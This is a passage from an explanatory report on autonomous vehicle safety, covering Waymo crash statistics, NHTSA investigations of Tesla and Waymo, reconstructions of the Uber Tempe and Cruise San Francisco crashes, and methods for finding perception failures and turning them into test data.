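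The percentage in the last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, the exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

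Waymo's methods have passed peer review. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, from which Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with all 1,692 federal crash reports on Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, then removed some, such as those in car parks or with a human driving, which left 736. They read the company's description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

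Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles, based on figures from Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, though because there were only 64 Waymo crashes, the statistical margin on that difference runs from about 61% to 76%.

The judgement about police reports could introduce a larger error. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 455 driverless Waymo incidents in the federal files for the same years. Counting all of them would give Waymo about nine crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate, because most were too minor for a human driver to report. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the IIHS researchers had wrongly dismissed about 140 crashes, more than twice as many as they counted. Their result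 for injury crashes, 81% fewer than for human drivers, is also close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. Another likely reason is that the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, and does not adjust for where Waymo's cars drive. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which an average human driver would have about two such crashes.

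### Objections to the comparison

A driverless car has no driver to injure, and it often travels empty between rides. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These figures measure injuries per crash, not how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag deployment rate is also 82% lower. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result, though they may still make the injury figures look better.

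The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, and old cars without modern safety equipment. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles addressed the difference in cars by adding a benchmark of newer vehicles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those vehicles. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because public mileage data do not record the driver's condition. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo outperforms average human driving where it operates, but how it compares with a careful driver remains unclear.

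Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, where it predicts 72. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169, and these now make up about half of the company's injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver probably hit the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

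Some of these drivers may have hit a car that braked for something that wasn't there, the false-object error described earlier. Jang's data show no sign that abrupt braking distorts the pattern, but the federal files do not record what the perception model detected, so false detections remain a possible cause of some of these crashes.

### Why raw counts cannot be compared

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving vehicles at Level 2 automation and above. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, and they are poorly suited to measuring safety. The original rules for driverless cars covered any physical contact, so companies had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Since June 2025, the reporting thresholds have been closer to those for human drivers. A fall in the number of reports after that date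 may therefore reflect the new rules more than better driving.

The IIHS researchers counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, including those with a supervisor on board, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox's low number could mean that its cars are safe or that they drove very little. Companies do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to tell the difference.

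Tesla accounts for most crash reports on Level 2 systems. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to Tesla's large fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Even with mileage data, a Level 2 crash rate would measure the combined performance of the car and the driver supervising it.

Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a car with no one at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. A tow also does not necessarily mean serious damage, because fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself. In 791 crashes, a tow truck removed only the automated car, compared with 159 in which one removed the other vehicle, even though the automated car was usually the one that got hit.

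The companies write the crash descriptions themselves and leave things out, so researchers who rely on the descriptions can easily adopt the company's view of a crash. Jang compared the descriptions with the tick-box entries on the same forms. In 20 of 112 crashes with a deployed airbag, the description did not mention the airbag. The wording can also affect which vehicle seems to have hit the other. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions, and of 26 crashes where the damage locations indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way.

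### Tesla in fog, dust and glare

NHTSA investigates possible defects in stages. In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after a Model Y using the system hit and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The case covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and followed nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

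Tesla's software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera image and tell the driver to take over. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes, and in each of them the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

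Tesla updated the warning system after the pedestrian's death. Analysis of the nine crashes found that the update would have affected only three, and might not have prevented even those. NHTSA also suspects that there were more crashes than Tesla reported, because the way the company labelled its data made some hard to find.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving over more than 50 reports of traffic violations. A year later, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they have not confirmed that it was active, so the crash cannot yet count as evidence about the software.

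### Would radar or lidar have helped?

The low-visibility crashes have revived the argument over cars that rely on cameras alone. Elon Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. After Tesla dropped radar in 2021, he also said that its cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. The second argument describes a real engineering problem. Two sensors can disagree about whether something is in the road, and software that acts on the wrong one may brake when the road is clear or fail to brake for an obstacle.

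Jalopnik counters that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar or lidar, so a car with either could have detected obstacles that the cameras missed. This argument is stronger for radar, because thick fog also scatters lidar's laser light. The comparison with human eyes is also weaker than it sounds, because people crash in fog too, and careful drivers slow down when they notice that they cannot see. According to NHTSA, Tesla's software failed to detect when poor visibility impaired its cameras.

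Still, the nine crashes don't show whether radar would make Tesla's cars safer, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars drove safely in similar conditions, and no matching fleet runs the same software with radar. NHTSA is also investigating the narrower question of whether the software recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time. An early warning might be enough at Level 2 but not in a driverless car, so the case for radar or lidar is much stronger for Tesla's robotaxis than for the cars it sells to private owners.

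More sensors would not prevent every kind of failure. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and Waymo has still had to issue several recalls.

### Waymo's recalls

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with NHTSA and provide a remedy. For software, the remedy is usually an over-the-air update, and the recall count includes every vehicle that runs the software, even those that have not malfunctioned.

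Several of Waymo's recalls concern roads that its cars should not have entered. One recall earlier in 2026 was over flooded roads. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because of floods. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

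The problem returned on the freeways that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the closures, and that Waymo restricted its cars on November 6, before the last three incidents. In another case, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

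California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents. By the end of November, Waymo had no permanent fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

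On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over officers' hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic:

1. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped.
2. Crossing traffic blocked the car's view of the officer.
3. The intersection ahead appeared clear, and the car moved forward without a new signal.
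4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

According to Tiền Phong, Waymo explained that the system did not reliably keep following the officer's command while the officer was out of view. Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the fault, and it finished updating its cars on November 6.

Waymo's cars have had a longer-running problem with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall in December 2025.

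In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update on every car. The update did not remove the defect, but it may have helped. Waymo's fleet was growing, and schools may have been watching it more closely, so the count could rise even if each car had improved. Waymo replies that it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but hard to weigh, because the period includes the summer holidays and police do not cite every violation.

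In January 2026, a Waymo car also struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the independent National Transportation Safety Board are investigating the crash. Until they publish their findings, it is unclear whether the car reacted late or could not have avoided the child.

### Where each failure arose

A driving system can fail at several stages. It can fail to detect something (perception), lose information about an object once it is out of view (memory), or detect objects without working out what they mean for traffic (interpretation). It can also choose a bad action despite a correct description of the scene (planning), or drive in conditions it cannot handle (operating limits). The table sorts the cases by stage as far as the public record allows.

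| Case | Evidence about the cause | Most likely stage | Could labelled images have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, low visibility | Vehicle ahead lost or never detected; late warning or none | Perception | Yes, for missed vehicles and impaired cameras; lost tracks need video |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Cause not public | Operating limits; possibly perception | Partly |
| Waymo, construction sites | Cars drove past ramp closures | Interpretation or planning | Partly |
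| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Cars entered lanes that cones or vehicles had closed | Interpretation or planning; operating limits | Partly |
| Waymo, officer's hand signal | Car stopped, then moved once the officer was hidden | Memory | No |
| Waymo, school buses | Cars drove on after first slowing or stopping | Memory, interpretation or planning | Probably not |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica | Investigations open | Unknown | Unknown |

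Tesla's low-visibility crashes are the clearest example of failures that an image dataset could expose. Developers could collect pictures taken in glare, dust and fog, label the vehicles in them, and count how many the perception model misses. They could also label how badly each condition affects the camera, as Zendel and colleagues did for WildDash 2, and test whether the system recognises that its view is impaired. Such pictures existed long before 2026. It is not publicly known whether Tesla ran such tests or how its software scored.

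To test how a system handles closed lanes, the dataset would have to label which lanes are open. An ordinary detection test gives a perfect score to a detector that draws a correct box around every cone, even if the system then drives between the cones. Some of the cars may have recognised the closure and still planned a path through it, and only a test that scores the path could reveal that. Floods are hard to label for a different reason, because a photograph can show water on the road but seldom its depth.

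No set of separate images could have revealed the hand-signal fault. A perception model would be correct to report an officer signalling stop in one frame and no visible officer in the next, where a lorry blocks the view. It could therefore score 100% while the car rolled into the intersection. Researchers would have a better chance of revealing the fault by running the same closed-loop scene with and without the lorry and checking whether the car keeps waiting.

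Testing for the school-bus violations probably requires video too. The red lights flash, so a single frame may catch them while they are dark. NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped for buses and then passed them, so in those cases the system had apparently registered some reason to stop. The test would have to continue until the bus switched its lights off.

By this count, only one of the six cases with a plausible cause is mainly a perception failure that images could have exposed. The share among all failures may differ, because perception errors that lead to an ordinary crash or needless braking attract less attention than a robotaxi that drives past a school bus, and companies rarely disclose them.

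### What the public record leaves out

Most of these cases became public because someone noticed them. Schools kept records of the cars that passed their buses, and police were present at the roadblock and at the intersection. A similar mistake on an empty road at night would probably go unrecorded. It would not appear in the crash files unless it caused a crash, and none of the 11 closed-lane incidents did.

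The causes of crashes are also poorly documented. Even a complete crash description usually covers the car's movements and the damage, but not what the software detected or planned. A smaller problem is that companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report confidential, including the description of what happened, though the IIHS study had to drop only two incidents for incomplete descriptions. Among the cases in the table, only Waymo's explanation of the hand-signal crash identifies a specific fault in how the system handled information, and outsiders cannot check that explanation.

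### How low crash rates and odd failures fit together

A rough calculation suggests that the closed-lane incidents are compatible with Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes. Waymo reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 23 million over the 40 days in which the 11 incidents occurred. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 87 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 15. Even if all 11 incidents had injured someone, Waymo's total would have been 26, less than a third of the human figure.

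A fleet can have a low crash rate and a serious defect at the same time. Much of its advantage over human drivers comes from never being drunk, tired or distracted in ordinary driving, which makes up most of the miles. Closed lanes make up such a small share of driving (fᵢ in the risk sum Σ fᵢqᵢ) that even a high failure rate there (qᵢ) barely changes the average.

The average is a poor guide to the risk for road workers, though, because they spend their whole shift in the situation where the cars fail. Failures can also cluster. If the software misreads one closure layout in a thousand, every Waymo car that reaches a site with that layout may make the same mistake, as three of them did on November 9, whereas mistakes by human drivers at the same rate would be scattered across many roads and days.

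Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study both exclude freeways, so they don't show how safely the cars drive there. California's ban therefore does not contradict them.

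## Two crashes reconstructed step by step

Investigators have published much of what the cars' software detected and planned before two crashes. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. In both cases the sensors detected the woman several seconds before the car hit her, so a simple missed detection does not explain either crash.

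### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo XC90 was travelling at about 45 mph on a road with street lights. Uber had fitted it with an experimental driving system that used lidar, radar and cameras, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, about 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

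| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
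| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains why the changing labels mattered. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It gave vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

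So after each change of label, the software had only one usable position for Herzberg, too few to calculate a speed. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software still predicted a path along the road instead of across it, because it assumed her goal was to follow the lane. She covered roughly nine metres at walking pace after the first detection, so a straight line through all her positions would have led into the car's lane.

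The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. One sentence in the NTSB's final report suggests that this was because there was no crosswalk. According to the report's fuller description, however, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing.

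When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but no signal alerted her when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within two limits, a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 5 m/s³. Braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

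A rough calculation shows how early the system needed a correct prediction. If deceleration increases at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking at 7 m/s². A car that starts at 20 m/s (45 mph) travels about 26 metres in that time and another 16 metres before it stops. At its original speed, the car would cover those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before that point.

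If the system had braked as hard as its limits allowed as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. The delay made the outcome worse, but by then the wrong predictions had left the system too little time to stop the car.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time.

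### Would a test have shown the faults in Tempe?

Only the wrong classification was purely a perception error. The table gives the simplest test that could have exposed each fault.

| Fault | Kind of fault | Simplest test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and changing class | Perception | Single frames for the wrong class, a sequence for the changes |
| Earlier positions discarded | Tracking and prediction | Recorded sequence |
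| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Prediction | Recorded sequence |
| Delayed and limited braking | Planning and control | Design review; closed loop to measure the effect |
| Inattentive operator | Human supervision | Monitoring of operators |

A single-image test could have shown that the software misclassified people pushing bicycles at night, but it would have needed lidar frames as well as photographs. Lidar supplied most of the classifications, and Herzberg became visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact. The test might also have made the error look minor, since "bicycle" is nearly right for a person pushing one. No test on separate frames could have revealed that the software discarded her earlier positions.

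A test on recorded sequences could have revealed this if it had compared the predicted paths with the paths people took. Suitable recordings probably existed, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

Other methods could therefore have found the main fault, but measuring its effects required a closed-loop test. Volvo simulated the crash with the XC90's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled because Uber's radars could interfere with Volvo's. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are optimistic. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, then tested a standard XC90 on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.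 The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the second crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted version of its review together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents. The main events were:

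| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crosswalk against the signal as the Cruise car and a Nissan accelerate towards it |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, then stops in the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends a braking command at 19.1 mph |
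| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops about 20 feet (6 metres) farther on |

The perception model had tracked the woman correctly all the way across the Cruise car's lane. About 4.8 seconds before impact, her predicted path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route. A Cruise camera then recorded the Nissan hitting her. After that, the software classified her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

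According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her if it had requested braking by the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It braked half a second later. Exponent also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the car did. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, unless the redacted pages contain an explanation. Exponent more plausibly concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people would have needed at least 1.1 seconds to react once she landed in the lane.

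What the car did next is harder to excuse. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the review, concerning the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position. They led to the dragging in this order:

1. The software's track of the object it was about to hit did not match the woman's real position. Koopman adds that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her.
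2. From this track, the collision detection system concluded that the impact was to the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit her.
3. After a side impact, the software was designed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software therefore did not accept the position as a place to stop, and it drove on.

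The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which put the system into a degraded mode. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again by then.

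### Would a test have shown the faults in San Francisco?

A single-image test could have shown that the model failed to recognise legs sticking out from under the car. Researchers would have had to stage the pictures with a dummy, since ordinary driving recordings are unlikely to contain such a view. This weakness may not have been decisive, because Exponent found that the woman's intermittent classification did not contribute to the car's response after the impact. At that stage, the software treated all objects other than vehicles alike. The error that mattered was in the software's estimate of her position, which it made from a sequence of measurements.

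A test on a recorded or staged sequence could have exposed the lost track and the wrong collision type. The sequence would have needed to include lidar data and impact signals as well as video, and to continue after the first contact. Even a replay that ended at the first stop could have revealed the plan to drive on, because the software made that decision before the car moved again.

Only a closed-loop test could have shown how far the car would drag someone and whether the slipping wheel would stop it. For that, the simulator would have to model a body caught under the car. The map would matter too, as the possible combinations show:

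| Collision type found by the software | Correct map | Wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Car stays where it is | Car stays where it is |
| Side | Car stays, since it is already in the outermost lane | Car drives on |

If Exponent's account is right, a closed-loop test with a correct map would have ended with the car stopped, and the engineers could have missed the fault.

Someone would also have had to think of the scenario. In Tempe, this was easy, because Uber already trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through an impact like this one as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The exact sequence was unusual, but nobody would have needed to predict it to run a broader test of whether the car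 stays put after hitting something it cannot identify.

### How common the faults were

A reconstruction can show that a fault exists, but one crash gives little information about how often the fault occurs. According to Cruise, this crash caused its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At 95% confidence, one event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between about one in 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million.

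Even that range covers only injuries, not every occurrence of the fault. The software may have misjudged the direction of other impacts without causing harm, for instance when nobody was under the car or the map was correct. The 950 cars Cruise recalled are those that could have the problem, so that number doesn't show how often it arises.

The Tempe record also doesn't show how often the fault occurred. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and none was a collision with a pedestrian. But the changing labels would not have led to a crash if the person stayed out of the car's path or the operator took over. To estimate how often the fault occurred, Uber would have had to search its recordings for people crossing away from crosswalks and count how often their labels changed.

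### Which cause was decisive

NTSB investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. They listed Uber's poor safety procedures, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. They also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash, that Volvo's braking system might have prevented it, and that later Uber software avoided it in simulation. When several changes could each have prevented a crash, asking what would have prevented it cannot identify a single decisive cause. It is therefore reasonable for an investigator who wants safer supervision to emphasise the operator and for a perception engineer to emphasise the discarded positions.

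Uber's simulation does not show which software fault mattered most either. The newer software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But Uber had changed several things in it, including how it classified objects, used their earlier positions and predicted crossings. Testing the old software with one change at a time would have been more informative.

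The same problem affects Exponent's choice of a root cause. It names the false finding of a side impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor, although by its own account the car would have stayed put if either had been absent. Quinn Emanuel states that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this narrowly true but incomplete, because a driverless car has to respond sensibly to other people's mistakes.

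Firms working for Cruise wrote both Cruise documents, and Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included Cruise's owner, General Motors. Koopman recommends assuming that the documents portray Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's statement that an alert human driver would not have driven on after the impact counts against the company that paid for the review, so it is more credible than the firm's statement that the first collision may have been unavoidable.

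## How a failure is analysed and turned into test data

The Tempe and San Francisco investigations each began after a car hit someone. Companies can study near misses in the same way and turn them into tests for the next version of the software. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which software flags probable mistakes, people relabel the data, and engineers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. An invented near miss shows what each step involves.

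Suppose a test car with a human supervisor is driving west at 50 km/h shortly before sunset. A cyclist in a dark jacket crosses the road ahead. The supervisor brakes 30 metres from her, and the car stops about 14 metres short of her. When the supervisor brakes, the cyclist is not on the software's list of objects.

### Noticing a failure without labels

Nobody has drawn boxes around the objects in that day's recording, so the company has to infer that the model made a mistake. The supervisor's braking is one weak clue, because people also take over to turn into a different street, and a supervisor who is looking at a phone won't react to a cyclist the model missed.

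Conflicts between sensors can also point to a failure. In this case, lidar measured a solid object from 55 metres onwards, while the camera model detected nothing there. Software can flag such conflicts even when nobody brakes, although steam or spray will cause some of them.

Software can also relabel the recording afterwards. As Yoo and colleagues point out, offline labelling can use later frames and far more computing power than a moving car has. In this recording, the camera model first detects the cyclist at 15 metres, when a building blocks the sun. A program can follow her track backwards from there to the first lidar measurement. This produces a box for her in 35 consecutive frames, or 3.5 seconds, in which the camera model missed her.

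According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a separate "Critic" model to flag poor driving in its logs, then uses those cases for further training in a simulator. A critic that judges driving will find the errors that matter most, but it may overlook a vision model's failure to detect a cyclist who stayed out of the car's way.

A company can also run several detectors on unlabelled frames and send the frames they disagree on most to human labellers. If three detectors give a cyclist confidence scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.9, labelling the frame would probably add little. The method cannot reveal weaknesses that all the detectors share, because detectors that miss the same cyclist agree.

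*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models trained on a well-chosen part of the data did about as well as models trained on all of it. This is some evidence that careful selection works in general, but it doesn't show that disagreement is the best way to select data.

### Replaying the recording

The engineers next run the recording through the software version that was in the car. If the camera model detected the cyclist this time, the cause might be outside the model, such as a computer that dropped frames. In this example the model misses her again, so the engineers correct one stage at a time and check whether the rest of the system recovers.

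| Change during the replay | Planned response |
|---|---|
| None | Drive on |
| Add the correct box to the camera model's output | Brake at 50 metres |
| Accept the lidar object without a matching camera box | Brake at 50 metres |

The planner works, since it brakes as soon as it receives a box for the cyclist. The camera model had detected her with a confidence of 0.2, below its threshold of 0.5, and the step that combines the sensors had dropped the lidar object because no camera box confirmed it. As in Tempe, more than one change would have prevented the failure. Trusting lidar alone would be quicker, but the car would then also brake for steam, so the engineers decide to work on the camera model. With an end-to-end model that has no object list, they could not insert a correct box in this way.

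The recording includes the supervisor's braking, so only a closed-loop simulation can estimate what the car would have done alone. If the car detected the cyclist at 15 metres, took half a second to respond and then braked at 6 m/s², it would have hit her at about 35 km/h, provided she was still in its path.

### Finding the triggering condition

The triggering condition is the feature of a scene that sets off a hazardous error in a system with no broken part. Engineers find it by editing the recording, changing one thing at a time.

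| Scene | Frames in which the model detects the cyclist, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 0 |
| Bright jacket | 2 |
| No bags on the bicycle | 0 |
| Sun behind the car | 34 |
| No dust on the camera's cover | 31 |

Removing either the sun or the dust restores detection, so this failure needed both. To check whether the same combination causes failures elsewhere, the engineers add low sun, dust, or both to 100 other scenes in which the model detects a cyclist. The model misses 4 cyclists with the sun alone, 3 with dust alone and 38 with both. If the two effects added up, it would miss about 7. The triggering condition is therefore low sun shining through a dusty cover. A team that added only one factor at a time to clean scenes would probably have dismissed both as minor.

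The editing itself could cause the model to make errors. As a control, the engineers can cut the cyclist out of a frame and paste her back in the same place, which should not change the model's output. They can also film a dummy on a bicycle at sunset on a closed track.

### Searching for groups of errors

Engineers can also use software to look for patterns in all the errors a model makes on labelled data, rather than starting from one incident. They aim to find an error group, or "slice", which is a set of inputs that share a feature people can name and on which the model does worse than on other inputs.

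Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps:

1. A network trained on pairs of images and text turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists.
2. A statistical model groups images that have similar lists, the same correct label and similar predictions from the model under test.
3. The same network turns phrases into lists of numbers, and the phrase closest to a group becomes its description.

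Domino was tested in 1,235 settings, each with at least one known group of inputs on which the model performed poorly because of scarce training examples, a misleading correlation or wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of the settings. The models classified photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, giving one answer per input, whereas a street scene may contain dozens of objects.

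*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for error groups among individual objects. Language models generate descriptions, such as "bicycle at night", partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a description if the detector's error rate rises with that score.

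On a benchmark of 21 kinds of detection failure defined by experts, 73% of the method's ten best matches for each group belonged to that group, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The new method also proposed 102 groups, compared with 3,666 for the earlier one, and this difference matters more to an engineer who has to read the results. Of the new method's groups, 74% corresponded to a real group, compared with 36% of the earlier method's.

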